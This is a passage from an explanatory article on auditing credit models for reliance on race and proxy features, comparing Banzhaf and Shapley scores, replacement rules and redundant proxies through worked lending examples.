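With a *fixed baseline*, the auditor replaces absent values with those of one reference applicant. This needs only the model and the reference, but the scores depend heavily on who the reference is. For the person with both P and Z at 1, P scores 1 and Z scores 0 if the reference has both at 0, but both features score 0 if the reference has both at 1. Likewise, a White reference applicant would give race a score of zero for every White applicant, even if the model used race openly. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, favour a baseline because they can prove that its scores are the only ones with certain desirable properties. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) avoids it because the reference is difficult to choose.

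With *marginal draws*, the auditor takes the absent values from a random member of the population, whatever the kept values are:

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)]

Here *f* is the model, *x*_S is the values kept from the applicant, *X*_rest is the values drawn at random, and E is the average. The auditor needs the model and a sample of applicants but not their later outcomes. Taking all the absent values from the same person preserves the links among them. QII, the measure from the previous section, draws each value separately, which breaks those links too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found explanations from separate draws the clearest of the variants tested, although separate draws also produce more unrealistic inputs.

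With *conditional draws*, the auditor takes the absent values only from people who share the kept ones:

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S]

This avoids unlikely combinations, but the auditor has to know how the absent features are distributed for every possible set of kept values, and real data soon contain too few matching records as more features are kept. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if nobody else shares any of an applicant's exact values, keeping even one feature leaves only that applicant to draw from, so all features receive the same score whatever the model does. With ten features, each Shapley value is a tenth of the gap between the applicant's output and the average, and each Banzhaf value is 1/512 of that gap. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

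Researchers have therefore tried to model the distribution. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended a popular Shapley program to do this. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained one neural network to generate plausible values for the absent features and, as an alternative, another to predict the coalition values directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained for tabular data. The auditor still has to trust the estimate, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two current packages for conditional scores, shapr and xplainfi, do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

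With *retraining*, the method that Pelegrina and colleagues used, the auditor trains a new model for every coalition, so absent features don't need to be filled in. Retraining requires the training data, the outcomes and the training method.

For the person with P and Z both at 1, the four rules give these scores:

| Rule | What the auditor needs | Score of P | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (P = Z = 0) | Model, one reference applicant | 1 | 0 |
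| Marginal draws | Model, sample of applicants | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional draws | Model, distribution of absent features for every coalition | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Retraining (outcome = P) | Training data, outcomes, training method | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Retraining matches conditional draws here because the model predicts the outcome perfectly. Suppose instead that loan officers had based their past decisions on Z, and that the lender then trained a model without Z that approves whenever P is 1. Z would predict the outcome better than P, so retraining with both features available would score Z at 0.3 and P at 0.2. These scores would correctly describe the officers' decisions but misdescribe the lender's model, which ignores Z.

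### Where the two-feature scores come from

The marginal and conditional scores differ because of a single coalition value.

| Features kept | Marginal draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| P and Z | 1 | 1 |

When the auditor keeps only Z, marginal sampling draws P from the whole population, half of whom have P = 1. Conditional sampling draws P from people with Z = 1, 90% of whom also have P = 1.

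With marginal draws, adding Z never changes the value, so Z scores 0. Adding P raises the value by 0.5 whether or not Z is present, so P scores 0.5. With conditional draws, Z adds 0.4 to the empty coalition and nothing when P is present, so its score is the average, 0.2. P adds 0.5 to the empty coalition and 0.1 when Z is present, so its score is 0.3.

With two features, Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal. Each feature can join only the empty coalition or the coalition containing the other feature, and both methods give each case a weight of one half. The difference between the two sets of scores therefore comes entirely from the replacement rule.

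The indices can differ when there are more features, but the replacement rule may still matter more. For example, the lender's rule from the previous section approves people who have a high income and either a favoured postcode or two years in the job. We can add race as a fourth feature that the rule ignores, and score a White applicant with a high income, a favoured postcode and a new job.

| Feature and replacement rule | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
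|---|---|---|
| Postcode, marginal draws | 0.281 | 0.292 |
| Postcode, conditional draws | 0.197 | 0.185 |
| Race, marginal draws | 0 | 0 |
| Race, conditional draws | 0.084 | 0.069 |

Changing the rule for filling in absent features shifts every score by at least 0.069 and determines whether race appears to matter, whereas switching between the Banzhaf and Shapley indices shifts no score by more than 0.016.

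### Should an unused feature score above zero?

Researchers disagree about whether Z should receive any credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it should not. In their example, one feature is an exact copy of the other, and conditional draws give both the same score even though the model uses only one.

This seems to contradict a basic property of the Shapley value, listed in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, that a feature which cannot change the prediction scores zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that this guarantee applies to the game rather than to the model. With conditional draws, adding Z raises the coalition value from 0.5 to 0.9, so Z gets a nonzero score even though the model never uses it.

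Their main argument is causal and distinguishes an applicant's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. An auditor can enter a different value for Z without altering P, and only the entered values cause the output. To find the effect of one entered value, the auditor should set it and leave the others with their usual distribution, as marginal draws do. This requires no theory of how race and postcode affect each other.

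Janzing and colleagues also report experiments on linear models in which marginal draws came closer to the correct scores. They defined the correct score as a feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly what marginal draws calculate for a linear model, so the experiments add little to the argument.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model on ten measurements from diabetes patients, and the model used only three of them. Conditional draws gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it was sensitive to a feature it never used.

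Frye and colleagues defend conditional draws, partly because marginal draws test the model on people who could not exist. Sliwinski and colleagues give the example of a medical model that must produce an output for pregnant men. A model isn't trained on such inputs, so its output may be arbitrary. Frye and colleagues tested the effect with programs that detect outliers, using data in which five of an outlier's 20 features broke the usual pattern. The programs identified every outlier correctly. Marginal draws failed to rank those five features highest in about a quarter of cases when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds when the data had the most noise. Conditional draws made far fewer errors. This test is especially hard for marginal draws because they create strange combinations of features, which outlier detectors respond to. The problem may be smaller for a lending model.

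Their other objection is closer to an auditor's concerns. They trained a neural network on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to reduce its dependence on the sex input. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to zero in the second version, but the conditional scores were similar for both. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove more generally that if two models agree on every realistic input, conditional draws give them the same scores.

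The marginal score of zero for sex is correct for an auditor who asks about direct use, although Frye and colleagues describe it as hiding the model's dependence on sex. An audit of proxies would score the inputs that reveal sex. A positive conditional score for sex does not show that a model is disguised, since the moving company's model would also get one.

In the two-feature example, Z's conditional score reflects a disparity that the auditor could have found by comparing approval rates. The model approves 90% of people whose Z is 1 and 10% of the others, a disparity of 80 percentage points. Z contributes 0.4 to the empty coalition, exactly half of that disparity, and zero after P. Conditional draws also lower the score of P, the only input that the model uses, from 0.5 to 0.3, which makes the actual proxy harder to detect.

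*RelShap* (2026) derives the same kind of transfer for a linear model in which one feature completely determines another. When the replacement rule preserves that dependency, half of the determined feature's score moves to the feature that determines it.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a middle way that accounts for both the model's output and how common the input is. A feature is then guaranteed to score zero only if it affects neither. The scores explain the output multiplied by the input's probability density, so an auditor cannot read them as changes in the chance of approval.

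### Matching the rule to the audit question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both rules are legitimate, because marginal draws are suited to explaining the model and conditional draws to explaining relationships in the data.

One of their tests used a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then set them to the average one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. This was expected, since a marginal score in a linear model measures the effect of moving a feature to its average, but a refused applicant would also want to know that effect. In another test, they tried to find the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response. The conditional ranking found more of them because it gave credit to genes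 that carried the same information as the ones the model happened to use.

Conditional draws can give a score to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths, and body mass index still received a score when they included it in the explanation. They suggest using such scores to detect reliance on a protected feature that a developer has removed, but note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

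For an audit of protected and proxy features, the choice works out roughly as follows:

- **Does the model use race itself?** Marginal draws are suitable, because a feature that the model ignores must score zero. Whole-model pivotality also works when all the features are yes-or-no, and it covers inputs that nobody has yet submitted.
- **Which proxies does the model use?** Marginal draws measure each input's influence, and the auditor measures its association with race separately.
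- **Does information about race reach the decisions by any route?** Conditional draws address this, but they don't identify the route or show whether the lender can justify it.
- **Which features predict the outcomes in the training data?** Retraining is the direct method.
- **Why did the model treat this applicant differently from that one?** A fixed baseline is appropriate, with the second applicant as the reference.

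The first two questions are the main ones for a proxy audit, so marginal draws are the natural starting point. Their weakness is that they produce unrealistic inputs, and this affects Banzhaf values more than Shapley values. Banzhaf's method weights all coalitions equally, and most coalitions keep about half the features, which is where the inputs are least realistic. Suppose a model has 20 features and the auditor takes all the absent values from one other person. Keeping ten features breaks the links between 100 of the 190 pairs of features, while keeping 19 breaks only 19. When scoring one feature, Banzhaf's method puts about 94% of its weight on coalitions that contain between 6 and 13 of the other 19 features, while Shapley's puts 40% there.

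Researchers have not agreed on a common standard. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) acknowledges the case for marginal draws but mainly uses conditional ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls conditional scores standard, whereas *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal draws. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this decision "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based methods and urges researchers to state which version they compute.

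An auditor may not be able to tell from the software's name whether its scores reflect marginal or conditional draws. One popular method for decision trees needs no sample of applicants, because it fills in absent features using the number of training cases that followed each branch. Covert and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation to conditional draws. But when Frye and colleagues compared methods on survey data about drug use, the branch-count method's scores were closer to those from marginal draws. Karczmarz and colleagues use the same branch counts for their Banzhaf values, so an auditor using their method also has to check which kind of score it produces on the data at hand.

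## Turning changes in the decision into one score

In a model with 20 features, each feature has 524,288 marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the other 19. To combine them into a single score, the auditor chooses Banzhaf or Shapley, which sets the weight of each coalition, and must also decide separately whether increases and decreases may cancel out.

### Whether opposite effects should cancel

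In the lender's scheme for low earners, the postcode always decided the outcome, but its opposite effects cancelled, so its Banzhaf and Shapley values were zero. Gender can also get values of zero in this way. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs, woman and part-time, and approves an applicant if exactly one is true. It approves full-time women and part-time men, and refuses everyone else. Changing an applicant's gender always reverses the decision, so the pivotality of gender is 1.

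Being a woman makes a marginal contribution of +1 for a full-time worker and −1 for a part-time worker. Gender's Banzhaf and Shapley values are therefore both 0, as they would be in a model that ignored gender.

Kulynych and Troncoso count flips in both directions, so their index avoids this cancellation. Researchers who explain individual predictions usually average signed changes, as Karczmarz and colleagues do. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) describes this kind of feature attribution as one of the most popular applications of Banzhaf values in explainable AI. The two scores have the same size when a feature changes the decision in only one direction.

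Partial cancellation is harder to notice than complete cancellation. Suppose one model favours women in three of four equally weighted kinds of job and penalises them in the fourth, while another favours women in two kinds and ignores gender in the other two. Gender's Banzhaf value is 1/2 in both models, even though only the first penalises women. Pivotality distinguishes them because it is 1 for the first model and 1/2 for the second.

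An auditor who has a feature's pivotality and Banzhaf value for the whole model can work out how often the feature helps and how often it harms. Pivotality is the share of coalitions in which the feature turns a refusal into an approval plus the share in which it turns an approval into a refusal. The Banzhaf value is the first share minus the second. If pivotality is 0.5 and the Banzhaf value is 0.1, the feature helps in 30% of coalitions and harms in 20%.

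The sign is useful for explaining one person's result. Datta, Sen and Zick describe "Mr. Z", a Black man born in 1984 with no history of smoking or drug use. Their model still predicted that he would be arrested. His Shapley values showed that race, birth year and gender contributed most towards that prediction. The model had race as an input, so this was direct use of race.

Averaging such scores over many people brings the cancellation back. For example, the exactly-one rule can be scored with marginal draws from a population in which half are women and half of each sex work part-time. Gender then scores +0.25 for a full-time woman and −0.25 for a part-time woman, so the average for women is 0, as it is for men. Gender would therefore appear irrelevant to the lender's decisions, even though being a woman helps full-time workers and hurts part-time workers.

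With marginal draws and independent features, the average signed score over the whole population is zero for every feature of every model, because each person's score measures a departure from the average output and these departures balance out. Karczmarz and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging. This gives gender a score of 0.25 under the exactly-one rule, which is too low. Gender would score 0.5 under a rule that approved all women and refused all men, yet it is decisive for everyone under both rules. The exactly-one score is lower because effects cancel within each person's score. When the auditor keeps only a woman's gender and draws her working hours at random, half the draws help her and half harm her.

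It is safer to compute pivotality first and then look at signed scores separately for each subgroup. An auditor who doesn't know which subgroups matter can divide the women into those with positive and those with negative gender scores and see what else distinguishes the two sets.

### How much each coalition counts

The two signed values differ only in the weight that multiplies each marginal contribution:

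Banzhaf value of *i* = Σ [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Shapley value of *i* = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

*n* is the number of features, *S* runs over the coalitions without *i*, and *s* is the number of features in *S*. Any average whose weights depend only on *s* is a *semivalue*, so both scores are semivalues. An auditor could also apply either set of weights to absolute changes.

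With ten other features, the weights work out as follows.

| Features already in the coalition | Coalitions of each such size | Banzhaf weight on each size | Shapley weight on each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 252 | 24.6% | 9.1% |

With ten other features, Shapley's method gives the empty coalition 93 times the weight that Banzhaf's does, and gives each coalition of five features just over a third of Banzhaf's weight. The gap widens as features are added. With 100 other features, about 96% of Banzhaf's weight falls on coalitions of 40 to 60 features, compared with 21% of Shapley's.

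This can make the scores differ widely. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who meet all eleven of its requirements, one of which is a favoured postcode. The postcode decides the outcome only when the applicant meets the other ten. Its Shapley value is 1/11, or 0.091, and its Banzhaf value is 1/1,024, or 0.001. An auditor who dismissed anything below 0.01 would clear the postcode on the Banzhaf score, even though the model refuses everyone without a favoured postcode. Comparing features with each other would avoid this mistake, because the other ten requirements have the same score. Similar arithmetic lowers the scores of redundant proxies, which the next section covers.

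The difference can also go the other way. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley reported "striking differences" between the indices in votes with a growing number of small voters. For example, suppose a scorecard has 100 minor items worth one point each and a postcode worth ten, with a pass mark of 56. The postcode decides the outcome for anyone with 46 to 55 points from the minor items. That happens in 68% of the combinations of minor items, so the Banzhaf value is 0.68. The Shapley value is only 0.10, because Shapley's method gives equal weight to each of the 101 possible totals, and the postcode decides the outcome at ten of them.

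### Letting features join at random

Another way to write the two values makes them easier to compare. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended coalition values to cases in which each player takes part with some probability. Let every feature other than *i* join the coalition independently with probability *p*. The average marginal contribution of *i* is then

*g*(*p*) = Σ *p*ˢ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

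The Shapley value is the average of *g*(*p*) over all *p* from 0 to 1. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this form to compute exact scores. Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* that the Banzhaf value is *g*(1/2).

For the examples so far, scored as whole models, this gives:

| Rule | Feature | *g*(*p*) | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
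|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and either other advantage | Income | 2*p* − *p*² | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| Income and either other advantage | Postcode | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| All three advantages | Postcode | *p*² | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Exactly one of woman and part-time | Woman | 1 − 2*p* | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the postcode matters most when *p* is 1/2, because it changes the decision only if the applicant has a high income but not a long time in the job. The Banzhaf value is the height of the curve at this peak, while the Shapley value is lower because it averages the whole curve. When the lender requires all three advantages, the curve rises more and more steeply towards *p* = 1, so the Shapley value is higher than the Banzhaf value. The two values are equal if the curve is a straight line, as it always is with two features.

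An auditor could also choose another value of *p*. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) lists these "binomial" scores alongside Banzhaf and Shapley, as well as the two extremes, in which the feature joins either an empty coalition or after all the others. The latter matches QII's method of replacing a single input while leaving the rest unchanged.

In the whole-model game, *p* is the share of applicants who have each of the other characteristics. If only a fifth of applicants work part-time, the exactly-one rule has *g*(0.2) = 0.6 instead of zero, because it favours more women than it penalises. The score still doesn't show the harm to part-time women. In the one-decision game, *p* is the chance that the auditor keeps each of the applicant's values, and no fact about the applicants determines what it should be.

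### What the axioms guarantee

Game theorists often defend an index by listing conditions, called axioms, that a reasonable score should meet, and proving that only that index meets them all. The table adds the condition that a feature should score zero only if it has no effect. This condition is absent from the usual lists, but it matters for a proxy audit.

| Property | Pivotality | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
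|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: features with identical effects score the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy: a feature with no effect on any coalition scores zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A feature that scores zero has no effect on any coalition | Yes | No | No |
| Additivity: adding two sets of coalition values adds the scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity: if all a feature's marginal contributions are at least as high in one model as in another, so is its score | No | Yes | Yes |
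| Efficiency: the scores add up to the total being explained | No | No | Yes |
| 2-efficiency: two features treated as one score the sum of their separate scores | No | Yes | No |

Symmetry stops a score from depending on a feature's name or position in the data. Additivity lets an auditor score a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees by scoring each tree separately and averaging the results. It also means that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies every score by the same constant, which an auditor would want when converting a disparity from a fraction to percentage points. Datta, Sen and Zick, however, say that additivity makes little intuitive sense for influence because of this scaling.

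*Voting Power* (Napel, 2017), a survey of the field, describes the transfer property, a counterpart to additivity for simple yes-or-no games. Suppose a lender has two models and could approve either applicants who pass both or applicants who pass at least one. The postcode's scores under these two policies must have the same sum as its scores in the two separate models. If it scores 0.25 in one model, 0.05 in the other and 0.20 when applicants must pass both, it must score 0.10 when passing one is enough.

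*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates, for model explanations, the theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies symmetry, the dummy property, additivity and efficiency together. The proof builds any set of coalition values by adding and subtracting simple rules, each of which requires a particular set of features. If a rule requires *t* features, the dummy property gives every other feature a score of zero, and symmetry makes the *t* scores equal. Efficiency, which the Banzhaf score does not generally satisfy, then fixes each of them at 1/*t*. Additivity combines the scores from all the rules.

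Dubey and Shapley characterised the Banzhaf index for yes-or-no games in a similar way, but replaced efficiency with the condition that the scores add up to the total number of pivotal cases divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. If a rule requires *t* features, each of them then scores 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. Napel concedes that this condition is artificial, and it comes close to assuming the answer. *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* (Valenciano and Laruelle, 2000) gives more transparent axioms for voting, and again only one of them separates the two indices.

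The two indices therefore differ only in how quickly each feature's credit shrinks as more features become jointly necessary. When two features are jointly necessary, each gets 1/2 from both indices. When three are, each gets 1/3 from Shapley and 1/4 from Banzhaf, and when eleven are, each gets 1/11 from Shapley and 1/1,024 from Banzhaf. So in a model with only three features, the signed Shapley and Banzhaf values differ by the same amount for every feature and rank the features in the same order.

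**Efficiency.** Under the lender's original rule, 37.5% of applicants are approved if each advantage is equally common and independent of the others. For an approved applicant with a high income, a favoured postcode and a new job, the gap to explain is therefore 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The Shapley values are 0.417 for income, 0.292 for postcode and −0.083 for the new job, which add up to 0.625. The Banzhaf values are 0.406, 0.281 and −0.094, which add up to 0.594 and leave 0.031 unexplained. Shapley values are therefore easier to present when someone has to account for the whole gap.

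Efficiency can hide a model's reliance on gender. The exactly-one rule refuses someone with neither characteristic and someone with both, so the total change is zero. Efficiency then requires the two scores to sum to zero, and symmetry requires them to be equal because the features play the same role. Both scores are therefore zero, however often either feature decides the outcome.

The applicant's new job also has a negative score, even though a high income and a favoured postcode already guarantee approval. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no minimal set of values that guarantees the decision. The paper proves that, for every number of features from four up, some yes-or-no classifier gives an irrelevant feature a Shapley value larger in absolute value than that of a relevant one. None of the axioms rules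 this out. An auditor should therefore not conclude that the applicant would have received a different decision without the feature that has the largest score.

**Merging two features.** Suppose the auditor treats postcode and time in the job as one block, which is kept or removed as a whole. With a pass mark of three points, the two features have Banzhaf values of 1/4 each, and the block has 1/2. Their Shapley values add up to 1/3, but the block's is 1/2. With a pass mark of four, the separate Shapley values add up to 2/3 and the block's is again 1/2, while the separate Banzhaf values still add up to 1/2, the same as the block's. If two columns record parts of the same thing, an auditor can therefore add their Banzhaf values to get the value for a single combined column.

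This guarantee covers only two features at a time. When all three advantages are necessary, their Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, but a block containing all three scores 1. Merging also changes the scores of features outside the block. With a pass mark of three, merging the other two features lowers income's Banzhaf value from 3/4 to 1/2. To score a larger group, an auditor has to run the model with the whole group kept and with it removed, whichever index they use.

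### Testing the case for Shapley

Datta, Sen and Zick choose the Shapley value for QII because it is the only score with symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity, as H. Peyton Young proved in 1985. The Banzhaf value also has symmetry and monotonicity, so their argument for Shapley over Banzhaf depends on efficiency. Their appendix cites a similar theorem for the Banzhaf value, which is the only score with symmetry, the dummy property, monotonicity and 2-efficiency.

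They defend efficiency by considering one person's decision. The scores then add up to the chance that a randomly chosen person would get a different decision, so if nearly everyone gets the same one, there is little influence to share out. This is a reasonable way to divide the gap between one applicant and the rest. It is less convincing as a measure of reliance, because two features can each be decisive for the same applicant, so reliance has no fixed total to divide.

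They also suggest that Banzhaf fits better when large sets of features have a significant influence on outcomes, and Shapley when even small sets might, but the weights don't support this. Banzhaf's method favours middle-sized sets, as the researchers note earlier in the same appendix. With ten other features, it puts 1.1% of its weight on coalitions of nine or ten, while Shapley's puts 18.2% there. Both methods weight large and small coalitions symmetrically, so this holds whether the coalition is the set of features that the auditor keeps or, as in QII, the set that the auditor replaces.

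Their census data seem to favour Banzhaf even by their own criterion, since no single input could change the classification of more than half the people. They accept, however, that the choice of weights is a modelling decision and that neither index accounts for which changes are possible. If an auditor could change only a few inputs at once, they suggest averaging over sets of up to that many inputs. If all the features are yes-or-no, they suggest weighting each combination by how often it occurs in the data.

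Karczmarz and colleagues argue instead that the Banzhaf value has a plainer meaning, the expected change in the prediction from adding the feature. They also argue that Shapley's use of orderings makes no sense for a model, because "man, 40" and "40, man" describe the same person. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because Shapley's weights don't require an ordering. Shapley's defenders still have to justify why every coalition size should be equally likely.

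### What the probabilities would mean for applicants

Voting theorists have tried to choose between the two indices by asking how people vote. In Philip Straffin's account, which Napel summarises, each voter has some chance of supporting a proposal. A voter's probability of being pivotal is the Banzhaf index if each voter's chance is a separate random number between 0 and 1, and the Shapley-Shubik index if all voters share a single random number. The shared number is Owen's *p*, which represents whatever makes a proposal popular or unpopular with everyone.

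In the whole-model game, an auditor can check these assumptions against applicants' records. Separate chances imply that yes-or-no features are uncorrelated, while a shared chance implies a correlation of 1/3 between every pair, as might roughly happen if general prosperity improved every characteristic at once. Real elections seem closer to a shared chance. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* found that the probability of a decisive vote was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, as a shared chance would imply, rather than to its square root, as independent voting would imply. But applicants' features can be correlated in ways that fit neither assumption. For example, postcode may be closely linked to race while both are unrelated to time in the job.

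This argument doesn't apply to the one-decision game, in which the auditor chooses the coalitions. If income and postcode are correlated, the replacement rule can reflect that, but the correlation is no reason to keep or remove them together.

The original explanation of the Shapley-Shubik index relied on a random order of voting. *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988) quotes Shapley and Shubik as treating this order as an indication of members' relative support, "with the most enthusiastic members 'voting' first". Napel adds that the pivotal member has special influence because the others may have to offer that member concessions. This reason for the weights doesn't apply to features such as an applicant's postcode, which have no preferences and cannot bargain.

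Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, give an account that applies better to classifiers. Members vote yes or no in random order, and the pivotal member is the one whose vote settles whether the proposal passes or fails. The probability of being pivotal equals the Shapley value if and only if the votes are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the members' names would not change the probability of any pattern of votes. An auditor could reveal an applicant's features in random order and note which one settles the decision. But features are rarely exchangeable. For example, if 90% of applicants have been in their job for a long time and 10% have a high income, swapping these two features would describe a different population.

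Laruelle (1999), in *On the Choice of a Power Index*, compared five indices by their properties and by the probability that a voter's support is necessary or crucial. Karczmarz and colleagues take from her work the advice to use Shapley when order matters and Banzhaf when it does not. Banzhaf would then suit a classifier that receives all its inputs at once. A lender that checks income first and requests a property valuation only for those who pass uses one fixed order, which Shapley would misdescribe by averaging over all possible orders.

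### How often the choice changes the ranking

The Banzhaf and Shapley indices never rank two features in opposite orders in a weighted vote, which includes any points score with a pass mark and no negative points. More generally, Napel explains that the indices can disagree about two players only if replacing either one with the other would sometimes harm a coalition's chances.

Napel gives a rare small example, again from Straffin, in which the two indices rank features differently. In lending terms, an applicant must have at least two of four financial advantages and at least three points from a second list, on which one item earns two points and three items earn one point each. Suppose one of the one-point items is a proxy for race. The proxy ranks below each financial advantage on the Banzhaf index (0.172 versus 0.188) but above each on the Shapley index (0.105 versus 0.093). An auditor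 who examined only the highest-ranked features might therefore catch the proxy under one index and miss it under the other, even though every feature in the model can only help an applicant.

Scoring each person separately and averaging the scores can remove this disagreement. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that, when features are yes-or-no and every combination is equally common, a feature that only ever pushes the output one way has the same average absolute score under any weights that sum to one. For a yes-or-no decision, this average is half the feature's pivotality. Under the lender's original rule, the postcode's score for individual applicants ranges from 0.031 to 0.281 by Banzhaf's method and from 0.042 to 0.292 by Shapley's, but the average is 0.125 by both. In Straffin's example, averaging absolute Shapley values over all possible applicants would rank the proxy below the financial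 advantages again, as Banzhaf's method does.

Real data meet none of these conditions exactly, so Karczmarz and colleagues also compared the rankings on four datasets, covering house prices, health, insurance and flight delays. They counted the swaps needed to turn one method's ten most important features into the other's, averaged over individual predictions. Models that combine many fairly shallow decision trees needed about one swap or fewer on three datasets and 3.1 on the flights data. Single deep trees needed between 1.7 and 6.8. They conclude that the two methods give essentially the same explanations. That fairly summarizes the dataset averages for the shallower models, but the two methods could give an applicant refused by a deep tree noticeably different lists of reasons. Some of that difference may come from rounding errors in the Shapley calculations, which grow with tree depth.

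## Several proxies for the same attribute

A lender that knows an applicant's postcode often has other inputs that point to the same district, such as the branch the applicant uses, the school they attended, an earlier address or the area code of their phone. These five inputs are *redundant proxies* if any one of them is enough to supply the same information or trigger the same decision. They are the hardest case for an audit that scores features one by one, because each matters only when the others are absent. If the auditor removes any one of the five and keeps the other four, the decision stays the same. Replacing one input at a time, as in the simplest form of QII, could therefore show no influence for any of them, even when the model relies heavily on the district.

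### Five flags and a missed payment

Suppose five inputs to a lender's model are yes-or-no flags, each for a tie to a district where most residents belong to a minority. The model adds 0.50 to the risk score of anyone with at least one flag. It also adds 0.05 for a missed payment, a legitimate feature whose effect doesn't depend on the flags. The auditor scores the features of an applicant who has all five flags and a missed payment against a baseline applicant who has none of them.

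Suppose *m* redundant proxies jointly carry an effect *a*. A proxy's marginal contribution to a coalition is *a* if the coalition contains none of the other *m* − 1 proxies, and zero otherwise.

- **Banzhaf:** each of the other proxies is present in half of the coalitions, so all of them are absent in 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ of the coalitions. The score is *a*/2ᵐ⁻¹.
- **Shapley:** when the features arrive in random order, a proxy contributes only if it arrives before all the other proxies, which has probability 1/*m*. The score is *a*/*m*.

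With *m* = 5 and *a* = 0.50, this gives:

| Feature | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five flags | 0.10 | 0.031 |
| Missed payment | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Five flags added up | 0.50 | 0.156 |

Shapley's method ranks every flag above the missed payment. Banzhaf's method ranks every flag below it, even though the flags together have ten times its effect. Of the 32 combinations of flags, the 31 that contain at least one flag add the full 0.50, so adding a flag makes a difference only when no other flag is included. Banzhaf's method gives that case the same weight as every other.

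The Shapley value has the same weakness, but it appears only with more proxies. With four flags, each would have a Banzhaf value of 0.063 and still rank above the missed payment. The Shapley value of each flag falls to 0.05 with ten flags and drops below the missed payment with eleven. Adding up the flags' Banzhaf values helps only when there are few flags, because with eight the total is just 0.031.

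The choice of baseline does not cause this. Suppose half of all applicants have all five flags and the rest have none. Suppose also that half of all applicants have missed a payment, and that the auditor takes all the absent values from one random person. Every score for the applicant above then halves, so the ranking stays the same. For an applicant with no flags, the risk falls only when the auditor keeps all five flag values, so each flag again gets a fifth of the effect under Shapley's method and a sixteenth under Banzhaf's.

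The school flag's effect is much easier to see in an applicant who has only that flag. Both methods give it a score of 0.50 against the original baseline, because the other four flags are already absent. Such applicants may be rare if the flags usually occur together, but an auditor who can run the model can test a made-up one.

An auditor needs redundant features to receive credit, since a lender could delete any four of the flags and keep the whole effect. Some researchers would consider this credit a fault. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) considers two identical models, either of which is enough. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, which the paper presents as a failure to detect redundancy. *MinShap* (2026) raises a similar objection about feature selection, because a feature that adds nothing once the others are known can still have a positive Shapley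 value. That matters to someone who wants the shortest list of useful inputs.

### Other rules with the same flags

A model that adds 0.50 only when an applicant has all five flags gives the same scores. Each flag matters only when the other four are present, which again happens in 1/16 of the coalitions and in a fifth of the orders of arrival. If the model instead adds 0.10 for each flag, every marginal contribution is 0.10, so both indices give 0.10. Rules that require two, three or four flags give different results.

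| When the model adds to the risk score | Shapley value of each flag | Banzhaf value of each flag | Five Banzhaf values added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for any one flag | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.156 |
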